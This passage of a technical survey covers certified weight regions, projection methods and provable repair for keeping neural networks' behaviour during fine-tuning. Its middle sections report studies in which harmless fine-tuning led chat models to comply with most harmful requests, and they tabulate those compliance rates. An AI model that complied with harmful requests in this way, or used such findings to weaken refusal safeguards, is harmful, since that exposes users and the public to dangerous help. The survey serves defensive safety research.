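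According to *TorchLean* (2026), the method's main weakness is that intervals do not record how values depend on each other. Suppose h lies between 0.9 and 1.1, two neurons both copy it, and the output is the first neuron minus the second. The output is always 0, but the interval method lets the two neurons vary independently and gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2.

For a classifier, an example is certified if the lower limit of the correct class's score is above the upper limit of every other class's score. Every network in the box then classifies it correctly, so the share of certified examples is a lower bound on the accuracy of every network in the box.

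This bound can be too low even if the intervals are exact. Suppose the box has a single weight w between −1 and 1, and the network classifies one example correctly when w > −0.5 and another when w < 0.5. Every network in the box gets at least one of them right, but neither example is certified, so the bound on accuracy is zero.

### Searching for a large box

To find a large box, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a *primal-dual* method. It turns the limit on errors into a price λ and looks for a box with a high value of

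size of the box + λ(δ − certified error).

The search alternates between adjusting the box and adjusting λ. If the certified error is above δ, the search raises λ, which penalizes errors more heavily and shrinks the box. If the error is below δ, the search lowers λ and the box grows.

In the two-weight example, let the size be log a + log b, which is largest when the area is largest, and let the constraint be a + b ≤ 0.2. For a given λ, the best choice is a = b = 1/λ. At λ = 5 both half-widths are 0.2, which breaks the constraint, so λ rises until it settles at 10, where both are 0.1.

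The search needs gradients, but accuracy changes in jumps, so the search uses "soft accuracy", the average probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The search may also stop at a box that slightly violates the limit. For both reasons, the last step computes a certificate for the finished box using the real accuracy. The guarantee depends only on this certificate, so a poor search can make the box small without making it unsafe.

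The largest boxes were not the most useful, because as the search continued, it mostly widened the limits on weights that hardly affect the output and left the weights needed for the next task almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save boxes at intervals during the search and certify each one. They then clip each update to the closest saved box or to the one that gives the lowest loss on the new data.

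Another option is to decide beforehand which weights need room to change. In one test, a small network learned two handwritten digits and then two more. With an ordinary box, accuracy on the second pair was only 20%. Fixing the 5% of weights that mattered most for the first pair raised it to 39%. Using a small sample of the second pair to choose which weights to leave free, and fixing the other 82.5%, raised it to 73%. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 15 to 25 percentage points. The guarantee for the first pair holds whatever the network learns next, but in this test it learned the second pair well only when the developer had a sample of that pair in advance.

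### From a sample to all data

The definition of δ-safe uses the average over all the data the task could produce, but a certificate uses only a finite sample. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues correct for this with the Hoeffding margin from the first section, which is 1.5 points for 10,000 examples at 99% confidence. Guaranteeing 90% accuracy therefore requires a certified accuracy of 91.5% on the sample. They also consider Chebyshev's inequality, which would require a margin of up to 5 points.

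They state the correction for a single updated network, but the same 1.5 points cover every network in the box, provided that the box was fixed before the sample was drawn. This matters because an update could select a network that does well on the sample and badly elsewhere. Consider the network in the box with the highest true error rate. Which network this is doesn't depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. With 99% confidence, its true error is at most 1.5 points above its error on the sample. The certificate limits the sample error of every network in the box, so this network's true error is at most that limit plus 1.5 points, and no other network in the box has a higher true error.

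The argument fails if the same sample was used to fit the box, because the worst network in the box then depends on the sample. In an extreme case, a network memorises 10,000 training images and guesses on all others. A box containing only this network has a certified accuracy of 100% on those images, and the 1.5-point correction is far too small. *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (2026) notes the same problem for a related kind of certificate, where choosing the model after seeing the sample invalidates the proof unless a separate bound covers the choice.

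Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say that the evaluation data should be held out during training, but the algorithm in their appendix fits the weights and the box to the same dataset. Computing the final certificate on fresh data that neither the training nor the search has used would solve this problem. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026), which studies how much a trained network depends on individual training examples, explicitly requires the regions of weights to be fixed before anyone looks at the validation data.

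Certifying several saved boxes on one fresh sample requires a slightly larger correction. Splitting the 1% chance of error equally among ten boxes, for example, raises the correction from 1.5 to 1.9 points.

### Several tasks in a row

A network that learns a series of tasks needs a certified region for each task. After each one, we compute a box around the current weights and intersect it with the earlier boxes by taking the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit for each weight. Every network whose weights lie in the intersection meets all the specifications so far.

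Suppose the two-weight model has moved to (0.3, 0.4), and a second task requires a score of at most 0.35 at (1, 0), which means w₁ ≤ 0.35. A symmetric box around the current weights allows w₁ to range from 0.25 to 0.35 and leaves w₂ free. Its intersection with the first box is 0.3 to 0.35 for w₁ and 0.2 to 0.4 for w₂. The intersection is never empty because it always contains the current weights. Further tasks can shrink it but never enlarge it, and in the worst case it becomes a single point.

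How soon that happens depends on how the tasks' regions overlap. *Effect of Spherical Parameter Space on Number of Non-Forgetting Tasks and Capacity* (2026) models each task's acceptable weights as a ball centered on the task's best weights, which are a random point. It proves that if the number of tasks is below a limit that depends on the radius of the smallest ball, the probability that all the balls share a point approaches 1 as the number of weights grows. Real tasks may not fit this model.

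A developer who keeps some of the old data can build a new box instead of shrinking the old one. At (0.3, 0.4), the first task alone would allow w₁ between 0.2 and 0.4 and w₂ between 0.3 and 0.5, which includes weights outside the original box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues give a version of the algorithm for this case that uses 200 stored examples per task for each new box. With so few examples, the Hoeffding correction at 99% confidence would be about 11 percentage points.

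Nested boxes go back to a 2022 method called InterContiNet, which Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, designed to stop networks from forgetting earlier tasks. They note that finding a common point of arbitrarily shaped regions is NP-hard, whereas intersecting boxes is easy. If a weight's old box has centre w* and half-width ε*, InterContiNet computes the new weight as

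w = w* + ε* tanh μ,

where training can set μ to any real number. A similar formula keeps the new box inside the old one. This is a direct parameterization, so InterContiNet needs no clipping.

After learning each task, InterContiNet starts with the largest box that fits and shrinks it until the certified accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the actual accuracy. In one test on images of clothing, accuracy after the first task was 95.3%. Setting the fraction to 95% guaranteed that later training could not push accuracy on the first task's training images below about 90.5%. Setting it to 5% lowered the guarantee to about 5%, but accuracy still stayed above 90% throughout.

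Wołczyk and colleagues compared InterContiNet with *elastic weight consolidation*, a standard method that discourages forgetting but doesn't rule it out. For each weight, it adds a penalty of (λ/2)F(w − w*)² to the loss, where w* is the old value and F estimates how much the old task depends on that weight. If the new task's loss falls at a constant rate g as the weight rises, the weight settles g/(λF) above w*, so a steep enough loss can move it any distance.

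A network learned the ten handwritten digits one pair at a time, and the table gives the average accuracies on all five pairs at the end. "Learning without Forgetting" trains the network to keep its old outputs on the new images.

| Method | Told which pair an image comes from | Must only say odd or even | Must choose among all ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 96.3% | 64.6% | 19.0% |
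| Elastic weight consolidation | 97.0% | 76.9% | 18.9% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 97.0% | 82.8% | 49.4% |
| InterContiNet | 98.9% | 77.8% | 40.7% |
| Training on all the data at once | 99.7% | 99.0% | 98.5% |

InterContiNet did best when the network was given the pair's identity, but on the hardest version no method that learned the pairs in sequence came close to ordinary training. On small colour photographs, with a larger network, Learning without Forgetting reached 93.0% in the easiest version and InterContiNet reached 72.6%.

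InterContiNet also can't handle batch normalization, a common type of layer that rescales values using running averages from training. Later training changes those averages, which affect the output but are not among the weights in the box. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest freezing the averages after the first task. Any certified region protects the old behaviour only if everything that can change the output is either inside the region or frozen.

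### Results on images and text

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues repeated the digit experiment with a network of two small convolutional layers and one dense layer. Their method's average accuracy was competitive with that of methods that offer no guarantee, and its boxes left more room for change than InterContiNet's, which often collapsed. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to find the box. InterContiNet took 70 seconds, including 52 to find its box, and plain training took 16.

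For photographs, they used ResNet-18, a standard image network. They trained all of it on the first task, but afterwards updated only a small classifier at the end. When the network only had to distinguish animals from vehicles, its accuracy was higher than that of the methods without guarantees, but its guaranteed minimum accuracy was lower than what those methods achieved in practice. This is expected because the minimum covers the worst possible later update.

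The experiments with language models are narrower than the paper's phrase "foundation model fine-tuning" suggests, because the language model itself stayed frozen. It converted each text into an *embedding*, a fixed list of numbers, and the tests trained only a single linear layer that classifies the text from that list. One set of tests trained the layer to recognise hate speech on one dataset and then updated it on five others. Another trained it to classify the sentiment of English texts and then updated it on other languages. The certificates usefully limit how much accuracy the classifier can lose on its original dataset, but they do not apply to text that a language model writes.

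Interval bounds work unusually well in this setting because, when the inputs to a linear layer are fixed, each weight affects only one class's score. The interval for each score is therefore exact, and all the scores can reach their worst cases at once. The bounds are loose only because they allow a different worst-case network for each example. As of October 2026, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker still trained only a classifier on top of the model's embeddings in their language-model tests.

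### Agents that keep avoiding known dangers

If we can list all the relevant inputs, no sampling is necessary. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, apply certified regions, which they call Rashomon sets, to agents trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a network learns from rewards which action to take in each state. Their method, published in April 2026, has three steps:

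1. Someone supplies a rule that labels an action in a given state as unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. The program lists every state with at least one unsafe action, along with the safe actions there.
2. It searches for a large box of weights in which the agent chooses a safe action in every listed state.
3. The agent trains on a new task, and the program clips the weights to the box after every step.

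The network gives each action a probability, and the method certifies the total probability of the safe actions. Let M be the largest number of safe actions in any listed state. If the safe actions' total probability is above M/(M + 1) in every listed state, for all weights in the box, then every agent in the box provably has a safe action as its most probable one in each of those states.

To see why, consider a state with k safe actions. Since k is at most M, their total probability is above k/(k + 1), so the most probable of them has a probability above 1/(k + 1). The unsafe actions together have a probability below 1/(k + 1), so none of them can be the most probable action.

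The condition is sufficient but not necessary. An agent that gives its one safe action a probability of 0.25 and each of four unsafe actions 0.1875 would choose the safe action, although 0.25 is below the required 0.5. Below the threshold, an update can raise the total probability of the safe actions and still make the agent switch to an unsafe one. For example, if the probabilities of two safe actions and one unsafe action change from 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40 to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the safe total rises from 0.60 to 0.61, but the unsafe action becomes the most probable.

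The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that every listed state has at least one safe action. The original agent must already meet the threshold. The program can make this easier by rescaling the scores, which makes the most probable action more probable without changing which one it is. The agent must also always take its most probable action, since an agent that chose at random could still pick an unsafe one.

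Under these assumptions the guarantee is certain rather than statistical, and it holds wherever the agent starts. It covers only the hazards of the original task. If the new task has different hazards, the agent must learn to avoid them from rewards alone.

Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into holes. In the new task, the holes are in different places. The next table gives averages over repeated training runs. A reward of 1 means the agent reached the goal.

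| Grid and training method | Dangerous states with a safe choice, old task | Runs without a fall, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, plain fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 × 4, elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 4 × 4, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 8 × 8, plain fine-tuning | 49% | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 × 8, elastic weight consolidation | 79% | 12% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
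| 8 × 8, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.88 | 0.88 |

After plain fine-tuning on the smaller grid, the agent still chose safely in 88% of the dangerous states, yet it fell into a hole in nine runs out of ten. A few unsafe choices are enough to cause a fall if they lie on the agent's usual path. SafeAdapt prevented these falls completely, and it reduced reward on the new task only on the larger grid.

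The agent's network also received a number that identified the task, which makes it easier to keep the old behaviour separate from the new. In a second game, where the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, the network had no such number. SafeAdapt again kept the agent safe in every dangerous state and matched plain fine-tuning on the new task. But the specification did not protect the agent's skill at finding good apples, and its reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with plain fine-tuning.

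### Why large networks have little room to move

Interval bounds grow looser as a network gets deeper. Suppose each layer has 100 neurons and every weight is 0.1 or −0.1. If the values in one layer can vary by r in either direction, interval bound propagation lets the input to each neuron in the next layer vary by 100 × 0.1 × r = 10r. Actual changes have mixed signs and mostly cancel, but the intervals are computed as if they all added up. In a network with four such layers, uncertainty in the first layer's values can grow a thousandfold by the output.

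A search for a large box therefore gives the early layers very narrow limits. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in deep networks these layers may become effectively frozen, so that only the last layers can adapt. Fine-tuning inside the box would then resemble the experiments that replaced only the classifier. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker found the same loss of precision when they added layers to an image classifier.

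Boxes also become tighter as the number of weights grows, regardless of depth. Suppose the two-weight example had 10,000 weights instead, with every input equal to 1 and the same slack of 0.2 in the score. In the worst case all the weights fall together, so the largest symmetric box allows each weight to move by only 0.2/10,000, or 0.00002. If the changes had random signs, each weight could move 25 times as far and the score would almost never drop by 0.2. The box excludes such changes because every update inside it must be safe, even one chosen by an adversary.

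Tighter methods exist. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' framework also allows zonotopes, which can represent trade-offs between weights, and Anisimov and colleagues mention ways to bound the outputs more precisely with more computation. *InTAct* (2025) constrains neurons' outputs rather than the weights. It records the range of values that earlier tasks used, limits how far the network's function can drift within that range, and lets it change freely elsewhere. This avoids blocking harmless weight changes, such as two that cancel each other out.

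### Approximate regions for language models

Methods that fine-tune a whole language model often use similar constraints but don't prove that they hold throughout a region of weights. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026), for example, minimises the loss on a new task while requiring that the loss on a set of safety examples rise by no more than a chosen amount. This constraint applies only to those examples and to the weights that training reaches.

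*SPARD* (2026) includes a projection step. If an update raises the safety loss above a limit, the method moves the weights back along the gradient of that loss, far enough to meet the limit if the loss were linear. In the two-weight example, where the score is linear, this would be better than clipping because it would leave the safe proposal (0.1, 0.9) unchanged. With a curved loss, the step can fall short. For example, if the safety loss is θ², the limit is 1 and an update proposes θ = 3, the projection gives θ ≈ 1.67, where the loss is still about 2.8.

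*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) derives a safe distance from the curvature of the safety loss at the current weights. This distance is also an estimate. For example, if the loss is θ⁴ and the current weight is θ = 0, the curvature is zero and the formula gives an unlimited safe distance, even though the loss exceeds any limit once θ is large enough.

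In research on language models, "safety region" also refers to a subset of the weights that supposedly controls safe behaviour. Freezing such a subset would be much simpler than certifying a box. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of finding one on four families of models. The subsets they found with ten different safety datasets overlapped only slightly to moderately, and even less after the researchers refined them with harmless queries. A developer who froze the weights identified with one dataset could therefore leave many of those identified with another free to change.

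## Fine-tuning and editing without touching protected behaviour

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can undo much of this training even when the new data is harmless. Qi and colleagues reported this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). Guo, Chen and colleagues showed how little data it takes in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026). They fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, on examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. Two of the versions had already received extra refusal training. The researchers then sent each version harmful requests and had another model judge how often it complied.

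| Starting model | Complied before | After 100 examples, all weights trained | After 100 examples, adapter | After 5,000 examples, all weights trained | After 5,000 examples, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| 256 extra refusal examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| About 10,000 extra refusal examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |

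Extra refusal training lowered the starting rate to zero but gave little protection afterwards. Adapters slowed the damage but didn't prevent it. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of other abilities as comparatively limited, which fits their second model, Qwen2.5-7B, better than it fits Llama. On a broad knowledge test where guessing scores 25%, Qwen fell from 74% to 70%, while Llama fell from 69% to 55%.

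The damage also varies between models. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) rated answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Training all the weights on 100 school maths problems raised the average score from 1.24 to 3.42 for Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 1.11 to 1.38 for Llama-3.2-3B. When they trained an adapter instead, Llama scored 1.10, slightly better than before training. The paper's data therefore don't support its statement that all fine-tuning increases harmfulness.

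Two defences against this are easy to confuse because both project updates. One keeps the outputs on a stored list of inputs exactly unchanged. The other makes updates orthogonal to the gradient of a safety loss, which preserves that loss only to first order.

### Updates that cancel on stored inputs

Suppose the network's behaviour must not change on a given list of inputs. We run the old network on these inputs and store every vector that enters each layer as a column of a matrix H for that layer. We then allow an update ΔW to a layer's weights only if ΔW H = 0, which means the stored vectors lie in the *null space* of ΔW, the set of vectors that ΔW sends to zero.

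The first layer receives the same input x as before, and (W + ΔW)x = Wx, so its output is the same. The second layer therefore receives exactly the vector we stored for it, and the same argument applies to it and every later layer, so the final output on x is unchanged. Each layer's biases must stay fixed, or we can treat them as weights on an extra input that always equals 1. The proof holds for any activation function. It also covers attention layers, because they use their input only through products with weight matrices.

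To enforce the condition, let the columns of Q be an orthonormal basis for the span of the stored vectors. Any proposed update U becomes ΔW = U(I − QQᵀ), which sends every stored vector to zero. A low-rank adapter BA meets the condition if AH = 0. The stored vectors remain correct after each update, so the same projection works for any number of updates.

In the two-weight model from the first section, protecting the input (1, 1) requires the changes to the two weights to sum to zero. Suppose a training step would move the weights from (0.4, 0.3) to (0.1, 0.9), which satisfies both specifications. Projecting the update gives (−0.05, 0.75) instead. The score at (1, 1) is still 0.7, so specification B holds, but the score at (1, 0) is now −0.05, which violates specification A.

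So the method guarantees nothing about inputs that are not on the list. For a language model, these include any rewording of a protected request, and any protected request followed by an answer that differs from the stored one. The probabilities for the first word of the answer stay the same, but if the model samples a first word other than the stored one, the rest of its answer is unprotected.

Each linearly independent stored vector removes one dimension from the allowed updates, so a layer with 4,096 inputs cannot change at all once there are 4,096 such vectors. A language model produces one vector per token, so a few thousand words of protected text can block every update to the layer. Ignoring directions in which the stored vectors have only small components allows more updates, but the outputs are no longer exactly the same. If the ignored part of a vector has length at most r, the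 layer's output changes by at most ‖ΔW‖₂ r, though later layers can magnify the change.

### Orthogonal at the start, harmful later

The other defence starts from a safety loss S, such as the average loss on a set of correct refusals. A small update u changes S by ∇S·u plus terms of second and higher order, so making u orthogonal to ∇S removes only the first-order term.

Training that starts out orthogonal to everything that matters for safety may not stay orthogonal. Suppose a model has two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, that both start at 0. The safety loss is θ₂²/2, so only θ₂ matters for safety, and the task loss is −θ₁ − θ₁θ₂. Under gradient descent with very small steps, θ₁ grows at the rate 1 + θ₂ and θ₂ grows at the rate θ₁. These rates are 1 and 0 at the start, so training at first moves only θ₁. After a short time t, however, θ₁ is about t, so θ₂ has grown to about t²/2 and the safety loss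 is about t⁴/8. This loss is about 0.0000125 at t = 0.1 and 0.0002 at t = 0.2, so doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

Springer and colleagues prove a general version using the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to small weight changes. If the starting model is already optimal for the safety behaviour, a small weight change Δθ raises the safety loss by about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ.

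If updates pointed in random directions, there would be little to worry about. In a model with a billion weights, a random update has on average only a ten-millionth of its squared length in any given set of 100 directions. But fine-tuning updates are not random. Let g be the gradient of the task loss at the start, and let G be the matrix of its second derivatives. The theorem has three conditions:

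1. Safety depends mainly on a few directions. F has d large eigenvalues, each at least λ, and all the others together add up to at most ε.
2. Training starts almost orthogonal to those directions. The part of g that lies in them has length at most ε.
3. The curvature of the task loss turns training towards them. If P projects onto the d directions, the length of F^½PGg is at least some positive γ.

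For a short time t, gradient descent moves the weights by

−tg + ½t²Gg + terms of order t³.

Condition 2 makes the first term almost harmless, and condition 3 ensures that the second pushes into the sensitive directions. Measured with F, the movement in those directions is at least γt²/2 minus a term proportional to εt and another of order t³. Half the square of γt²/2 is γ²t⁴/8, which is the fourth-power law. In the example, g = (−1, 0), Gg = (0, 1) and γ = 1, so the formula gives t⁴/8 again.

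The last step of the proof has a gap because ½ΔθᵀFΔθ is an approximation, and the proof only bounds its error to order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for short times. A counterexample keeps the same task loss but uses the safety loss (θ₂ − θ₁²/2)²/2. All three conditions hold with the same values as before, but training happens to follow the curve of zero safety loss closely, so the safety loss grows only like t⁸/128. At t = 0.4 it is about 600 times smaller than in the first example. The fourth-power law therefore needs a further assumption, for example that the safety loss is exactly quadratic.

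The experiments test other parts of the theory. Springer and colleagues estimated F from 100 safe answers and found that a few eigenvalues dominate, which supports the first condition. They also computed an overlap score, roughly ΔθᵀFΔθ, for models fine-tuned on seven datasets. When they trained all the weights, the most harmful datasets generally had higher scores. One exception was a set of 100 Alpaca examples that other researchers had picked for their tendency to break safety. It raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70, but its overlap score was not clearly different from those of harmless data. When they trained adapters instead, overlap scores had no clear relation to harm.

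The paper presents the score as a way to assess risk before deployment. The score requires the finished update but no safety test. The researchers did not measure how the damage grows over time, or γ, which would have taken too much computation. The fourth-power law remains untested on real models.

### What projection can still achieve

Springer and colleagues conclude that null-space projections and other first-order defences are insufficient. However, their theorem concerns ordinary training that starts orthogonal to safety, and a defender of projection can reply that projecting every step is a different procedure. In the first example, removing the θ₂ part of every update keeps both θ₂ and the safety loss at zero throughout training. If every update satisfies ΔW H = 0, the outputs on the stored inputs also never change, whatever the curvature of the task loss.

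This reply works less well when the sensitive direction turns as the weights move. Take the second safety loss, (θ₂ − θ₁²/2)²/2. At the start only θ₂ matters, so we might project out any change to θ₂ and hold it at zero. By the time θ₁ reaches 1, the safety loss is then 0.125, compared with about 0.004 without any projection. If we instead recompute the safety gradient at each step and remove the part of the update along it, the loss is about 0.0015 with a step size of 0.1, and smaller steps reduce it further.

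Springer and colleagues allow for this by calling projection a "snapshot solution" unless it keeps tracking the sensitive directions. I think the paper's conclusion should be narrower: a projection fixed at the start gives no lasting protection for a general safety loss, and one that follows the safety gradient may work well in practice but has no proof. Exact null-space updates do have a proof, but only for the stored inputs. A certified region of weights avoids the problem by limiting where training can end up, whatever path it takes.

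### The routing explanation

Guo and colleagues instead argue that refusal training mostly teaches a model to link its internal recognition of a harmful request to a refusal, and that refusals are lost when fine-tuning disrupts this link in the last layers without erasing the recognition. They agree with Springer and colleagues that safety depends on few directions. The largest Fisher eigenvalue accounts for 49% of the sum of the top 64 on safety data and 27% on science questions. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the largest eigenvalue in one part of the final layer rose 11.2-fold for safety data and 1.2-fold for science questions.

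Their best evidence is that refusals come back easily. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring compliance back to 0%. Starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" changes no weights, yet it lowered compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with the most refusal training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one with 256 extra examples.

The researchers also copied the original model's internal state after the final layer into the fine-tuned model, at the position where the answer begins. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing, but it is weak evidence of where the damage happened. Only a rescaling and one matrix multiplication come after that point, so copying the state there would restore almost everything even if the damage had happened in earlier layers.

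Guo and colleagues also tested whether a few examples with harmful gradients cause the damage. They used two published methods to choose the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. Compliance still reached 53% to 71%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. This is consistent with Springer and colleagues' conclusion that a harmless-looking start offers little protection, although Guo and colleagues selected data rather than projecting updates.

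The two explanations are compatible, since one concerns how training reaches the sensitive directions and the other concerns which layers contain them. The routing account gives some support to projection. Guo and colleagues call for methods that directly protect the routing directions during fine-tuning, and a projection that follows those directions would be one. They tested only models with 7 or 8 billion weights, so we don't know whether much larger models behave the same way.

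### Patches for part of the input space

We can restrict the inputs on which an update changes the function, instead of restricting how it changes the weights. In a ReLU network, the inputs that share one pattern of active neurons form a *linear region*. In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li (2021) correct a faulty region by adding a small patch network that is active almost nowhere else.

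The patch combines a correction p(x), which is linear plus a constant, with a support function s(x), which is 1 on the faulty region and falls to 0 a short distance outside it. If K is at least as large as |p(x)| for every allowed input, the patch is

h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + Ks(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + Ks(x) − K).

Inside the region, s is 1, so h(x) = ReLU(p(x)) − ReLU(−p(x)) = p(x). Where s is 0, neither ReLU receives a positive number, so h(x) = 0.

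In Fu and Li's example, the network is f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), and its output must stay between 0 and 2 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. At (0.9, 0.9) the output is 2.6. All the violations are in the region where both neurons are active and therefore f = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. The correction they give, −(x₁ + x₂)/2, enforces the upper limit but violates the lower one, because it changes the output at (0.2, 0.4) from 0 to −0.3. Subtracting a third of 3x₁ + x₂ − 1 instead works, because it reduces the maximum output in that region from 3 to 2 and keeps the minimum at 0.

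Fu and Li's theorem covers the regions outside the patched one, provided that s falls steeply enough. A region that does not touch the patched one keeps exactly the same outputs, so the patch preserves every property that depends only on those outputs. In a neighbouring region, outputs near the border can change, and the theorem guarantees only that the region still meets the specification being repaired if it met it before.

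A patch can also break properties of the whole function, such as a Lipschitz bound. In the example, if s falls from 1 to 0 as x₁ + 2x₂ drops from 1 to 0.9, the patched output is 1.0 at (0.8, 0.1) and 1.5 at (0.79, 0.08). That is a slope of about 22, while the original network's Lipschitz constant was about 3.2.

In tests, patches had very little effect elsewhere. Fu and Li corrected 100 misclassified digits from a test set of 10,000, and accuracy on that set rose from 98% to 99%, which is what correcting those 100 images alone would give. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same images lowered it to 82%. On a simplified aircraft collision-avoidance network, they repaired all 87 faulty regions without breaking any of the 79 correct regions they checked.

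However, a patch barely improves the network outside the region it repairs. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, used patches to correct 100 digits obscured by artificial fog, but accuracy on 9,000 other foggy digits did not improve. A lookup table of the 100 correct answers gave the same result in under a second. Adding 500 patches also increased one network from about 150,000 parameters to 318 million, and classifying a single image then took a minute. Tao and colleagues also point out that if two inputs in one linear region need incompatible corrections, the program returns a wrong network without reporting a failure.

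### Edits that install a property

Changing the existing weights avoids the extra size and can improve results on similar inputs, but it does not exactly preserve behaviour on other inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur showed how to find a provably correct repair by linear programming, but their method modifies the network's architecture. Tao and colleagues' method leaves the architecture unchanged. On the foggy digits, it corrected all 100 images and raised accuracy on the others by 19 to 32 percentage points, depending on the network. Accuracy on clear digits fell by 1.3 to 2.7 points.

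In *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, Tao and Thakur look for the smallest change to the weights that makes every input in a given set produce an allowed output. Their method writes bounds on the outputs as linear conditions on the new weights. For example, if an input x lies between 1 and 2, then wx is at most v whenever v ≥ w and v ≥ 2w, whatever the sign of w. If a ReLU follows, y is an upper bound on its output whenever y ≥ v and y ≥ 0. In later layers the method changes only the biases, because multiplying unknown weights by unknown bounds would not be linear. Any solution to the resulting linear program is a correct edit, but the program may miss some valid edits.

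Editing a network to satisfy one property can break another. Suppose a network computes ReLU(wx + b) with w = 2 and b = 0, and we require an output of at most 1.5 for all x between 0 and 1. The nearest parameters that comply are w = 1.75 and b = −0.25. But this edit lowers the output at x = 2 from 4 to 3.25, which violates any requirement that the output there be at least 3.5. If we include that requirement in the edit, the nearest solution is w = 2 and b = −0.5, which meets both requirements.

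The same thing happens on real networks. Tao and Thakur's method succeeded on all 423 problems that asked for a single property, in at most 45 seconds each. When they asked for every property listed for a network, including those it already satisfied, the method succeeded on 62 of 66. In another test, they edited an image classifier so that 50 foggy photographs were provably classified correctly even after tiny alterations. The share of ordinary test images with the same guarantee fell from 75.8% to 71.5%.

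Fine-tuning a model to pass a verifier can leave it with fewer robustness proofs than it had before. A sentiment classifier was proved robust on 60 of 66 sentences before fine-tuning aimed at proving all 66, and on only 52 afterward. Tao and Thakur's edit achieved all 66 and lowered overall accuracy by about half a percentage point.

In the later paper *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, the same researchers, Tao and Thakur (2025), enforce limits on a network's gradients instead of its outputs. Both methods guarantee only the properties included in the edit. One way to include more in an output edit is to add the null-space condition ΔW H = 0 to the linear program and hold the biases fixed. The condition is linear in the weights, so the program can still be solved efficiently. Any solution installs the new property and leaves the outputs on the stored inputs exactly unchanged,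 but there may be no solution if many inputs are stored.

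## Pruning and quantization

Developers fine-tune a model to change what it does, but they usually prune or quantize it only to save memory and computation. Ideally, the compressed network would compute exactly the same function as the original, which is possible for some ReLU networks. For other networks, we have to bound how much compression changes the outputs.

### Removing neurons without changing the function

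A ReLU neuron is *stable* if it is always active or always inactive on the allowed inputs. A neuron that is always inactive outputs zero, so we can delete it. A neuron that is always active computes a linear function plus a constant, so we can often merge it with others.

For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and a network has four hidden neurons:

- v₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- v₂ = ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ + 1)
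- v₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1)
- v₄ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The output is v₁ + 3v₂ + 5v₃ − v₄. Since x₁ − x₂ is never above 1, v₃ is always zero. v₁ and v₂ are always active, so v₂ = 2v₁ + 1. Substituting this gives an output of 7v₁ − v₄ + 3, which needs only two neurons.

*Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) proves that such changes are correct for whole layers. A layer needs no more always-active neurons than the rank of the matrix of their incoming weights. If every neuron in a layer is stable, the layer is linear and we can fold it into the next one by multiplying the two weight matrices.

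This kind of compression doesn't change the network's outputs on the allowed inputs, so it preserves every input-output property on them, including properties that compare runs, such as monotonicity. It guarantees nothing about other inputs. At (2, 0), for example, the original network in the example above outputs 20 and the compressed one outputs 15. Later fine-tuning may also affect the two networks differently, because it could make v₃ active in the original network, and the compressed network no longer has v₃.

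The hard part is finding the stable neurons. To check one neuron, we can maximise and minimise its input over all allowed inputs to the network. Each of these problems is a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables (here, one for each neuron's state) must be 0 or 1. Solving one can take exponential time, and earlier methods had to solve at least one for each neuron.

Serra and colleagues speed up the search for stable neurons by using a single input to rule out many neurons at once. Their algorithm first runs the training data through the network and discards every neuron that takes both states. A solver then looks for an allowed input that puts as many of the remaining neurons as possible into the state they have not yet taken. The algorithm discards those neurons and repeats the search until the solver proves that no allowed input can switch any remaining neuron, which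 means that all of them are stable. The median speedup over the previous method was 83 times on handwritten digits and 183 times on CIFAR-10.

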